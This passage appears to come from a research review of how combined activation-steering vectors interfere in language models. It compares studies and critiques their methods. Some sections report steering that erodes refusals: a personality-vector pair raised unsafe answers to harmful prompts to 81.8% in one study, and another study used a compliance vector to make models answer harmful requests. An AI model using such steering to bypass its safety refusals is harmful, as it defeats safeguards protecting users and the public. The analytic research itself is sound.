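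If honesty and sycophancy are separate but share a later processing stage, each vector alone could have little effect on the other trait's score, yet the two could weaken each other's effects when combined. This could happen even when only answered questions are counted and the effects are measured in log odds.

With only one honesty vector, it would be unclear which meaning of honesty the result applies to. Testing a separate vector for each of the three meanings takes 16 conditions rather than 24, because the four conditions without honesty steering can be reused in all three comparisons.

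The three-way interaction takes the most data to estimate. It combines eight averages, so its variance is 8σ²/n if the averages are independent, twice that of an interaction based on four. With rates near 50%, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 3,200 prompts per condition, or 25,600 answers for the basic eight conditions at one set of coefficients. Ong and colleagues generated five times that many answers for each model in their single-vector study.

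## What happens when pairs of traits are steered together

Steering a model with two trait vectors at once usually weakens at least one trait. In the largest study, 37% of pairs kept both traits, 39% lost one and 23% lost both. Other researchers report that adding vectors works well. Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly researchers steered, which traits they chose and what they counted as success. Most of the studies measured interference, which means that a trait scores lower under both vectors than under its own vector alone. These studies can't show whether the two vectors interact.

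### Five vectors in Llama 2

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots ran an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024). They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours: agreeableness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration, sycophancy about politics, and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They measured the share of answers that matched each behaviour.

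They first merged all five vectors into one and applied it at a single layer. They made eight merged vectors by summing or averaging, with or without each vector's tuned coefficient, in both directions. At layer 15, most of these had weaker effects than the individual vectors, and some had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, one meant to reduce myopia increased it. None kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking.

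Van der Weij and colleagues then added each of the five vectors at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when their vectors were used alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less, and less reliably. Sycophancy hardly changed, but its vector had also failed on its own. They had expected vectors at different layers to interact, but concluded that this was a smaller problem than merging the vectors.

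Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. Averaging five vectors cuts each one to a fifth of its strength, so its effect would shrink even if the vectors didn't interact. In the weighted sum for reducing the behaviours, the sycophancy vector had a coefficient of −5, against −0.5 to −2 for the others. It may therefore have made up much of the sum, despite having almost no effect on sycophancy. The separate vectors also had more chances to work, because the researchers tried 81 strengths for them. Finally, using different layers keeps the vectors apart only briefly, since the residual stream contains all five from layer 15 onwards.

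### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards every pair of 19 general traits, including anger, sarcasm, optimism and conscientiousness. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest strength in the study. They then chose among three labels by comparing each trait's score in the pair, from 0 to 100, with its best score with its own vector alone.

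| Label | Condition | Pairs | Average cosine between the vectors | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points | 64 | 0.13 | 106.1 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points | 67 | −0.02 | 85.1 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 points | 40 | 0.24 | 56.3 |

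They also classified each trait by how it responds to a single vector. A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points at the highest coefficient, averaged over the layers tested. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. Of the 19 traits, 3 were natural and 16 were steerable.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
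|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All 40 destructive pairs combine two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcastic or angry with evil. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors in a combination, and that destructive interference concentrates where the model is already easiest to manipulate.

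The published definitions leave some doubt about the counts. A pair in which both traits fall from 95 to 70 qualifies as both dominant and destructive, and the paper doesn't explain which label applies. In the constructive group, the three natural pairs average a combined score of 171.5, which leaves an average of 102.9 for the other 61. The definition requires a sum of at least 100, so nearly all of those 61 pairs would have to score just above 50 on both traits. The counts may therefore be based on a looser rule than the published one.

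### Why natural traits appear to be anchors

The 20-point threshold partly explains why no natural trait appears in a destructive pair. If a second vector cancels the whole effect of a natural trait's own vector, the trait's score typically drops by only about 10 points. To drop by more than 20, it would have to fall well below its unsteered level, whereas a steerable trait can cross the threshold by losing only part of its gain.

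In the following invented example, every vector loses half its effect when the experimenter adds a second one.

| Trait | No steering | Own vector | Both vectors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 85 | 93 | 89 | 4 points |
| Steerable | 10 | 80 | 45 | 35 points |

With these scores, two natural traits would form a constructive pair, a natural and a steerable trait would form a dominant pair, and two steerable traits would form a destructive pair. Zeng and colleagues found this same pattern, but here it arises without anything special about natural traits. Steerable traits with smaller gains could still form constructive pairs. For example, a trait that starts at 40 and reaches 76 under its own vector would score 58 in the pair, only 18 points lower.

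The labels don't fully determine the result. A vector for apathy, which makes the model put in minimal effort, could have cut a natural trait such as loquaciousness from 85 to 40. If the apathy score had also fallen, the pair would have been destructive. This didn't happen in any of the 48 mixed pairs, which is some evidence that the natural traits are hard to suppress. Zeng and colleagues could test this more directly by applying each steerable trait's vector alone and measuring how far the natural traits fall.

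The destructive pairs may also have been steered too strongly. If two vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.24, the average for this group, adding both with coefficients of 2.5 moves the residual stream as far as one vector with a coefficient of 3.9. The study used no coefficient above 2.5 for a single vector. Overlapping vectors also push in each other's direction, so adding both should raise both trait scores if scores kept rising with the push. Instead, the group with the most overlap had the lowest scores, which would make sense if the combined push went past the point where trait scores peak. Zeng and colleagues report no coherence ratings for the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the text had become incoherent.

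The second vector may not cause all of each fall in a trait's score. The trait's best score under its own vector could come from a different layer or a lower coefficient than the pair used. Suppose a trait scores 85 under its own vector at a coefficient of 1.5, but 70 at 2.5. If it scores 65 when the pair is steered at 2.5, the higher coefficient accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost.

Sampling noise is probably a smaller concern. For the 22 traits with detailed records, scores at the highest coefficient had an average standard deviation of 16.9 over about 200 answers. The standard error is therefore about 1.2 points if the answers are independent, though repeated answers to the same question would raise it. The pair results have no variance estimates, so pairs close to a threshold could have the wrong label.

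### The missing conditions

To separate cross-effects from interactions in these results, Zeng and colleagues would need each trait's score under every other trait's vector alone, also at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5. For 19 traits, this means 19 × 18 = 342 new conditions, or 68,400 answers at the 200 per condition used in the single-trait tests. The interaction formula also needs the baseline and the score under the trait's own vector at the same layer and strength, which the single-trait tests already provide.

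The choice of questions also affects how much suppression the test can detect. Suppose a steerable trait scores 10 at baseline, 80 under its own vector and 45 under both. If the second vector alone lowers the trait from 10 to 3, its cross-effect is −7 points and the interaction is −28. But the trait could fall by at most 10 points from baseline, so the floor may hide most of the second vector's suppressing effect unless the questions bring out the trait without steering.

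Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run norm-matched controls, so even a large interaction would not show that these two traits in particular affect each other.

Another useful test would compare steering with both vectors at a coefficient of 1.77 against steering with each one alone at 1.77. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their combined push is about as long as that of a single vector at 2.5. The comparison would therefore show whether the interference persists when the total push stays within the range of the single-trait tests.

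### Predicting which way scores will move

Feng and colleagues judge adding vectors more favourably, but their test was easier to pass. They adapted a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into realistic scenarios, steered the model with sums and differences of vectors, and had a judge rate the answers from 1 to 5. Before each test, they predicted which way the scores would move.

| Vectors | Result |
|---|---|
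| Outgoing + compassionate | High extraversion and high agreeableness |
| Outgoing − compassionate | High extraversion, lower agreeableness |
| Outgoing − solitary | More extraversion than with outgoing alone |

Both scores can move in the predicted direction even when the vectors interfere with each other a great deal. They would still do so if each vector lost half its effect in combination. The last combination tests only one trait, because outgoing and solitary are opposite ends of extraversion. Their vectors point in strongly opposing directions, so subtracting one is much like adding more of the other.

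The first combination, outgoing and compassionate, is also a limited test because the model's compassion score was already near the maximum. In the separate single-vector tests, which used ratings from 0 to 100, the model scored 90.8 for compassion without steering, and a coefficient of 1 raised the score only to 95.9. The combination was therefore very likely to score high on agreeableness unless the outgoing vector made the model much less agreeable.

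When Feng and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, the questionnaire scores rose almost in proportion to the coefficient, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. They could have used these trends and each vector's effect on the other trait to make a stricter prediction, a specific score for each combination. The difference between the predicted and observed scores would be the interaction.

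### Writing styles at full and reduced doses

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found clear losses with each of the several methods they tried for combining two vectors. They made vectors for 36 writing styles, including sarcasm, rhyme and emoji use, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before combining the vectors, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave each style its highest score while keeping average coherence at 75 or more.

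| Method | Qwen, average fall in trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, average fall in trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after orthogonalisation | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Vectors at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of vectors with their tuned coefficients | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
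| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The paper describes the losses as at least 15%, but the figures in the table are points on a 0-to-100 scale. Single vectors averaged about 76 points in Qwen and 72 in Llama, so the relative losses range from 22% to 52%.

The methods fail for different reasons. The first two keep each vector at its tuned coefficient, and the text becomes largely incoherent. The last two keep the text readable but weaken the vectors. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared coefficient at twice the average length of the model's vectors, then averaged the two unit-length vectors, so each was added at about the length of a typical vector. That corresponds to a coefficient of about 1, the low end of the range from 1 to 5 they had searched for single vectors, so some of the loss probably comes from adding the vectors at lower strength. The middle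 method halves each vector's strength, but only when both styles work best at the same layer. When their best layers differ, the middle method and the orthogonalised sum are both identical to using different layers.

Subbiah and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of van der Weij and colleagues, who had more success with separate layers. But the earlier study asked the model for a single-token choice between two options, so strong steering couldn't ruin a long passage of text. Subbiah and colleagues scored free text and steered with both vectors at full strength.

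One style also dominated in many cases. With the unit-length method at layer 20, Qwen averaged 63.0 on the first style in each pair and 49.7 on the second, and Llama averaged 55.8 and 42.6. The order of the vectors can't explain the gap, because this method treats both vectors the same. The styles listed first may have been easier to steer. The averages could also understate dominance within pairs, because cases where the first style is stronger offset cases where the second is. When vectors keep their original lengths, as in the pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested, the longer one may dominate too. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that each additional vector makes the length and direction of the sum harder to control.

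Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors for emails and summaries. A judge rated how well the text matched each style, from −2 to 2. With four vectors, most methods averaged zero or below. The benchmark groups styles that complement each other, so conflicts between styles probably did not cause all of the decline.

For the unit-length methods, weaker steering is again part of the explanation. Averaging two vectors applies each at half the shared coefficient, and averaging four applies each at a quarter. If the vectors are perpendicular, the length of the combined vector also falls, from 71% of the coefficient with two vectors to 50% with four. This may be why coherence rose as the researchers added vectors, and they suggest increasing the coefficient to compensate.

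### The combined effect on unsafe answers

*Persona Non Grata* steered models towards Big Five personality profiles and counted how often they gave unsafe answers to about 380 harmful prompts, a behaviour that none of its vectors was meant to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, it added each trait's unit-length vector at every layer from 8 to 15 with a coefficient of 1. For profiles with several traits, it summed the vectors.

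Steering toward high conscientiousness and high agreeableness together produced unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, more than any other profile. Describing the same personality in the prompt instead produced them 3.8% of the time. The steered profile also had the highest rate of unsafe answers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at 60.0%, compared with 28.8% for the neutral profile.

An additive account offers a partial explanation for Llama. If **r** is the refusal direction and **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the two trait vectors, the combined movement along **r** is

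α(**v**₁·**r** + **v**₂·**r**)

The conscientiousness vector pointed away from refusal more than any other trait's, and neuroticism was the only trait whose vector pointed towards it. The paper found that a trait vector's alignment with refusal predicted how vulnerable Llama was when steered with one trait at a time. Alignment didn't predict the effects of combining traits in Qwen3.5-9B, where the paper reports nonlinear effects even though the average cosine between traits was low in all the models (about 0.09 in Llama).

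These nonlinear effects could arise even if the personality traits don't interact. The outcome depends on whether the model refuses, and refusal may have a threshold. Under steering, Qwen3.5-9B gave unsafe answers only 9.4% of the time on average, and because that rate can't fall below zero, additive effects could look nonlinear. Llama averaged 61.8%, which left more room for the rate to fall but less for it to rise.

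Unlike the other studies, this one includes all four conditions needed to test for an interaction: a neutral profile, high conscientiousness alone, high agreeableness alone, and both together. The interaction would measure how the two vectors jointly affect unsafe answers, not whether the model became both conscientious and agreeable.

### Perpendicular vectors for language, compliance and brevity

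Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that vectors can simply be added, in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer in another language, comply with harmful requests, and write briefly. They argue that earlier attempts failed partly because researchers chose poor layers and strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, and the compliance and brevity vectors at layer 14, each with a coefficient of 6.

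Their overall score is a harmonic mean, which penalises a low value on any one measure:

score = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

If a model scores 0.9 for language, 0.9 for compliance and 0.3 for relevance, the harmonic mean is 0.54, while the ordinary average is 0.70. The harmonic mean is a sensible way to find settings that score well on every measure at once. But it doesn't show which measure fell, and it can't be compared directly between combinations that use different measures.

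In all four models, steering towards language and compliance together scored higher on average than asking for both in the prompt. Steering towards language and brevity generally scored lower than prompting, and its scores varied more between languages. Steering with all three vectors scored higher than prompting in every model, again with a lot of variation.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The language and compliance vectors were close to perpendicular at all depths, while the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. They also point to Qwen2.5-32B, where adding the compliance vector lowered the overall score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

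A simpler explanation, suggested by the comparison with prompting, is that a prompt is much easier to beat when the test includes compliance. Models readily follow an instruction to be brief, but they often refuse a harmful request even when told not to refuse. The three-way result fits this explanation, because steering beat the prompt even though the language and brevity vectors overlap.

The brevity measure may also penalise languages that need more tokens to express the same content, because it compares the number of tokens in the steered answer with the number in a baseline answer. For example, if steering cuts an English answer to 40% of its original length, it scores 0.6. The same content in a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens would be 60% as long as the English baseline and score 0.4. Kang and colleagues found more overlap between the language and brevity vectors for languages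 that need more tokens, so token counts could explain both the overlap and the lower scores.

The overlap also appeared in layers after those where the vectors were added. Zeng and colleagues' results don't suggest that perpendicular vectors are enough. Their dominant pairs had an average cosine of −0.02, closer to zero than the constructive pairs' 0.13. An average near zero can hide large positive and negative values, so settling this would require the cosine of each pair.

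### Why the verdicts conflict

| Study | Models | Traits combined | Layers and strengths | Main outcome | Can an interaction be calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weij and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Five behaviours at once | One merged vector, or layers 11 to 15 with a shared coefficient from −2 to 2 | Merging mostly failed; separate layers worked for two behaviours | No, cross-effects are missing |
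| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | All pairs of 19 traits | Layer 20, 2.5 each | 64 constructive, 67 dominant, 40 destructive | No, cross-effects are missing |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Ends of the Big Five | One layer | Scores moved in the predicted directions | Not from the questionnaire test |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Writing styles | Layers 16 and 20, tuned or equalised strengths | Two vectors cost 16 to 40 points per trait | No, cross-effects are missing |
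| *Persona Non Grata* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and others | Big Five profiles | Layers 8 to 15 in Llama, 1 each | Additive account fits single traits in Llama but misses combinations in Qwen | Yes, for the rate of unsafe answers |
| Kang and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen models | Language, compliance, brevity | A separate layer for language, tuned strengths | Language and compliance beat prompting; language and brevity generally didn't | No, single vectors were scored only on their own trait |

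Some of the conflict comes from the combined strength of the two vectors. Zeng and colleagues used the highest coefficient for both vectors at once, and Subbiah and colleagues found that the text broke down when both vectors kept their tuned strengths. Coefficients from different studies aren't directly comparable because some researchers scaled their vectors to length 1 and others didn't.

The result also depends on which traits are paired. An answer can be in German and comply with a request without conflict. But the 171 pairs include some that Zeng and colleagues expected to clash, such as somber and humorous. Steering toward two such traits at once may fail because one answer can't easily show both.

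The measures would give different verdicts on the same results. The steerable trait from the earlier example scores 10 without steering, 80 under its own vector and 45 under both vectors. Feng and colleagues' test would count this as a success because the score rose in the predicted direction, while Subbiah and colleagues would report a loss of 35 points. Zeng and colleagues would call the pair destructive if the other trait fell by as much. The verdict from Kang and colleagues' comparison would depend on how well a prompt did. The interaction would be negative in any case, but its size depends on how the second vector alone affects the trait. It would be −25 points if that vector alone brought the score down to 0, and −35 if it left the score at 10.

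## Whether interference comes from the vectors or from the traits

Much of the interference in combined steering seems to come from the vectors, because other ways of steering can strengthen several traits at once where simply adding the vectors together largely fails. The evidence is best for personality traits such as humour and sycophancy, and weaker for tones of voice, where even the most successful method loses more than half its effect when it steers two at once. No published method for reducing the interference shows that the traits are separate inside the model.

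### The argument from repair

Suppose two vectors each raise their own trait from 10 to 80, but adding both vectors raises each trait only to 45. The traits may exclude each other, or adding the vectors may be a poor way to produce both at once. If a different intervention raises both traits to 80 at once, in the same model, on the same prompts and with equally readable text, the traits don't exclude each other. The shortfall must have come from the vectors or from how the experimenter combined them.

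This conclusion is only about compatibility. Two traits that share a single dimension can both easily reach 80, because raising one also raises the other. To show separate control, a method would also have to raise each trait while keeping the other low.

The argument is weaker when the method is flexible and trained, because training may create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. In the extreme case, an experimenter could train an intervention until the model wrote one particular flattering refusal. That would show that the later layers can produce those words, but not that the model's ordinary mechanisms for flattery and refusal can work together. The objection is less serious if the method has few trained parameters, keeps activations close to those the model produces without intervention, and works on prompts it wasn't trained on.

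### Directions extracted for two traits at once

A joint-target direction is less open to this objection, because it comes from text in which the model already shows both traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted such directions for pairs of "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality. The eight functions are the introverted and extroverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition. The theory has little support in modern psychology, and the researchers use it only as a source of labels for behaviour.

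A large Llama model wrote a short self-description for each of more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. The model under test then played each character and answered a questionnaire, which gave each character eight scores from 0 to 100.

To get the direction for one function, the researchers took the ten characters that scored highest on it and the ten that scored lowest. The model answered five open questions as each character, and they calculated the difference in means between the two groups. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeated the procedure. This produced a new vector for the pair without adding the two single ones.

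They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that bring

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

as close as possible to the joint direction, where u₁ and u₂ are the two single directions. The residual is the length of whatever the weighted sum misses. Because the joint direction has length 1, the sum explains 1 − residual² of its squared length. A residual of 0.38 gives 1 − 0.144, or about 86%.

The next table gives the average residuals over 12 pairs, with the explained share in brackets. For the unrelated pairs, the researchers fitted a joint direction using two functions unrelated to it.

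| Model | Matching pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 (86%) | 0.77 (41%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 (88%) | 0.77 (41%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 (96%) | 0.38 (86%) |

A random vector leaves a residual of 1.00, and even unrelated functions leave less than that, so they have something in common. This may be because some characters, such as Aladdin, score high on most of the functions. Gemma's directions overlap more in general, and for half of the pairs one of the two weights is at most 0.15, so the joint direction is nearly the same as a single one. Its low residuals therefore don't show that its traits combine better.

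Choosing characters by summed scores also favours a linear result. If activations change in proportion to each score, the characters with the highest sums will differ from those with the lowest by roughly the sum of the two single directions. The ranking doesn't require both traits to be strong, since scores of 100 and 40 count the same as 70 and 70. Ranking characters by the lower of their two scores would be a harder test. But with only ten characters at each end, some of the residual is probably sampling noise.

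An equal sum of two single-trait directions can fit their joint direction much less well than a weighted sum. For introverted thinking (checking logic) and extroverted intuition (exploring possibilities) in Llama, the fitted weights were 0.93 and 0.25, and the residual was 0.37. If the single directions also have length 1, these figures imply a cosine of about −0.14 between them. An equal sum would then explain only about 60% of the joint direction, compared with 86% for the weighted sum.

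The same calculation gives a stranger result for introverted thinking and extroverted feeling in Gemma. The weights were 1.89 and 1.00, both positive, and the fit explained 96% of the joint direction. But the two single directions must be almost opposite, with a cosine of about −0.95, and the joint direction has a cosine of about −0.8 with the direction for extroverted feeling. A vector extracted for both traits together might therefore weaken one of them.

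Zai and colleagues steered with only one joint direction, the one for thinking and intuition in Llama, and both scores moved. They didn't steer with the weighted sum, so it is unknown whether the missing 14% affects behaviour. Small parts of a vector can matter, as they did for long answers in the curvature experiments described earlier.

The steering test also can't show that steering brings both traits to full strength, because the unsteered model already scored 88 on thinking and 86 on intuition. The scores come from the model's own questionnaire answers, which may not match how it writes. A direct test of the argument from repair would use traits on which the unsteered model scores lower, and compare the joint direction, the weighted sum and the plain sum at equal length.

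### Vectors trained on steered activations

Sequential Adaptive Steering tries to solve a different problem. The first vector changes the activations, so a second vector extracted from an unsteered model may no longer point in a useful direction. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, therefore extract the vectors one after another:

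1. They train a linear classifier to tell high from low examples of the first trait, and use its weights as the first steering vector.
2. They record activations for the second trait both without steering and with the first vector added at random strengths.
3. They train the second classifier on this mixture, and use its weights as the second vector.
4. They repeat the process for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors applied.

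Suppose the high and low examples of trait B differ in two numbers, x and y, and the vector for trait A changes only x. Adding that vector at random strengths makes x an unreliable sign of trait B. The classifier learns to rely on y instead, so the new vector for trait B overlaps less with the vector for trait A.

The main test used three vectors, each at its own layer, to steer Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 rated short answers to a Big Five questionnaire from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

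| Vectors | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 |
| Trained in sequence, random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Training in sequence moved all three traits much further and damaged the text less. The choice of layer matters just as much, since the effect nearly disappeared at random layers (last row).

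The profile is useful for the argument from repair. In the earlier Big Five experiment, an extraversion vector in LLaMA-3-8B lowered neuroticism by about as much as it raised extraversion. Here both traits rose together, so the model can express the combination. But the table doesn't include each trait's score under its own vector, so it can't show whether the three traits reached full strength.

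The comparison with separately trained vectors may also be unfair. Hoppe and colleagues set a limit of 50% on the increase in perplexity, and the separate vectors far exceeded it, so they may have been too strong. The researchers report that sequential training gives higher trait scores at any given perplexity, but their poster describes that comparison as varying the strength of a single vector.

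It is also unclear why the method works. Training the vectors in sequence greatly reduced the cosines between them, and the researchers credit this for the improvement. But when others orthogonalised Big Five vectors, the cross-effects barely shrank. Testing orthogonalised vectors at the same layers would show whether sequential training does anything besides reduce the cosines.

### Gates that decide where each vector acts

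MAT-Steer is designed for cases where one vector overcorrects or cancels another because both act on every token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each vector a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation:

h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

Gₖ(h) = σ(wₖ·h + bₖ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias might be 0.9 at "harmed" and close to 0 at "the". The method then rescales h′ to the length of h.

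Training adjusts the vectors and gates while the model stays fixed. The main goal is to make steered activations from bad examples resemble activations from good ones, in their whole distribution as well as their average. One added penalty keeps the gates closed on text that is already good, a second (for sparsity) keeps the number of open gates low on bad text, and a third pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular.

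Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and bias. The baseline closest to plain addition is inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers every token equally.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

These results give little evidence about whether traits can coexist. Each dataset measures one quality on its own questions, so no answer has to show two at once. The gates might succeed by letting only one vector act at a time. The researchers also trained ITI on all the datasets mixed together, which isn't the same as adding three separately extracted vectors.

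A second test scored five qualities of the same answer, including helpfulness and coherence, and MAT-Steer beat ITI in 72% of comparisons. But the winner was the answer with the higher average score, which can rise even if one quality gets worse.

An ablation, which tested parts of the method separately, suggests that choosing where to intervene helped more than changing the angles between the vectors. Matching the activations of good examples raised accuracy on truthfulness from 49.9% to 53.8%. Adding the sparsity penalty raised it to 56.7%, while adding the perpendicularity penalty instead raised it only to 54.4%.

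Ghasemi and colleagues later compared MAT-Steer with plain addition on pairs of personality traits in the same model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the traits' scores averaged 1.42 without steering, 1.51 with MAT-Steer and 2.04 with plain addition. MAT-Steer didn't reduce coherence, so it probably steered too weakly for interference to matter.

### One rotation for all the traits

Ghasemi and colleagues propose ORBIT, a method that rotates the activation towards the wanted traits instead of adding a vector to it. This deals with vectors that have unequal lengths, partly cancel each other or make the activation too long.

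For each trait, ORBIT takes the difference in means and a second direction that captures most of the remaining variation between examples. The directions for all the traits span a small subspace, and at each token ORBIT changes only the part of the activation inside it. The method first measures the activation's movement along each trait direction. If the movement is negative, the trait gets a weight equal to the size of the movement, and otherwise it gets a weight of zero. ORBIT then turns the part inside the subspace to point along the weighted sum of the trait directions, without changing its length.

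Suppose two trait directions are perpendicular. If the inside part is (−3, −4), the weights are 3 and 4, and the target is (0.6, 0.8). The rotation gives (3, 4), which is positive for both traits and still has length 5. If the inside part is (2, −1), only the second trait has a weight, and the rotation gives (0, 2.24). This corrects the second trait but removes the first completely, so the rotation doesn't prevent every conflict, although later layers and tokens may restore the first trait.

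ORBIT makes this change at every layer, just before each attention and MLP step. It can also add a "boost" afterwards, an ordinary push towards each trait that still has a weight.

The researchers tested five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) and five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise). The table gives the average gain per trait over the unsteered model, on a scale from 0 to 10.

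| Test and model | Plain addition, one trait | Plain addition, two traits | ORBIT, one trait | ORBIT, two traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.26 | 0.74 | 2.56 | 2.27 |
| Personality, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.60 | 0.03 | 2.19 | 1.78 |
| Personality, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Tone, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.95 | 0.66 | 2.31 | 0.88 |
| Tone, Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.78 | 0.93 | 2.93 | 1.37 |
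| Tone, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.69 | 2.28 | 1.11 |

ORBIT also does better with a single trait, so its advantage on pairs can't all come from fixing interference. A fairer measure is how much of the single-trait gain remains when two traits are steered at once. For personality traits, ORBIT keeps at least 81% of that gain in every model, while plain addition keeps between 2% and 73%. This is the best published evidence that a large part of the interference comes from plain addition.

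For tones, ORBIT keeps only 38% to 49% of its gain, not much more than the 33% to 36% under plain addition, so some of the tones themselves may conflict. These percentages are rough, though, because the unsteered scores for the same tones averaged about 4 in the single-tone tests and about 5 in the paired tests. The judge may score differently when it rates several tones at once.

The boost seems to raise scores more than the rotation does. In a separate test on pairs of personality traits in Qwen, the average score was 2.13 with plain addition at zero strength, which should be the same as no steering. Rotation alone raised it to 2.43, and rotation with the boost raised it to 3.51. About three quarters of the gain came from the boost, which adds vectors at many layers but only at tokens that need them. Adding vectors can evidently work for these traits if the experimenter chooses the places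 and amounts well.

ORBIT's joint rotation still appears to matter. When the researchers rotated separately for empathy and sycophancy and summed the changes, empathy went from 6.75 to 6.88 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 1.88. With ORBIT, empathy reached 8.75 and sycophancy 3.44. It isn't clear whether the separate rotations also had a boost. The scores are also all multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is an average over just 16 answers.

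### Gradients from a nonlinear classifier

K-Steering is meant for cases where the best direction depends on the current activation, as it does when a trait score is strongly curved. It trains a small neural network to recognise all the traits from a model's activations. During steering, it calculates which change to the current activation would most increase the network's outputs for the wanted traits, and takes a step that way:

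h′ = h + η∇ℓ(h)

Here ℓ combines the outputs for the wanted traits, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. If a push towards the first trait changes which direction leads to the second, the gradient changes too, so the step can adapt in a way that a fixed sum of vectors can't. But a step can raise the network's outputs without changing what the model writes, because the network learns to recognise traits, not to cause them.

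K-Steering's developers reported that it beat strong baselines on combined behaviours in three model families. In tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, it did worse than simply adding the vectors on nearly every pair test. With two personality traits it gained at most 0.13 points, and with two tones it scored slightly below the unsteered model. They allowed it one step per token, and more steps might have helped.

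This failure is weak evidence about the traits, because K-Steering also worked poorly on one trait at a time. In Qwen, it didn't change the average score for single tones. A method's failure on a pair can be evidence of a conflict between the traits only if the method works on each trait alone.

### Evidence of a real conflict

A simple way to check whether two traits are compatible is to ask the model for both in the prompt. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* that most studies of combined steering leave out this comparison, although instructions are the usual way to control a model and a strong baseline. The result can depend on the wording and order of the instructions, so they use ten versions of each instruction and average over every order.

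The table shows what each pattern would suggest if a plain sum fails and every method works on single traits.

| Another steering method | Prompt for both traits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The vectors or the way they were added caused the interference |
| Fails | Works | The traits are compatible, but the steering methods share a weakness |
| Works | Fails | The model resists the instruction, or steering uses an unusual route |
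| Fails | Fails | The traits conflict in this model, or the task leaves no room for both |

Models often refuse to be evil or deceptive even when the prompt asks for it, so a failed prompt alone is weak evidence that the traits conflict. Failure under every method, including prompting and fine-tuning, would be much stronger evidence. The conflict is in the model if people can write an answer that the judge scores high on both traits, and otherwise it is in the task or the definitions of the traits.

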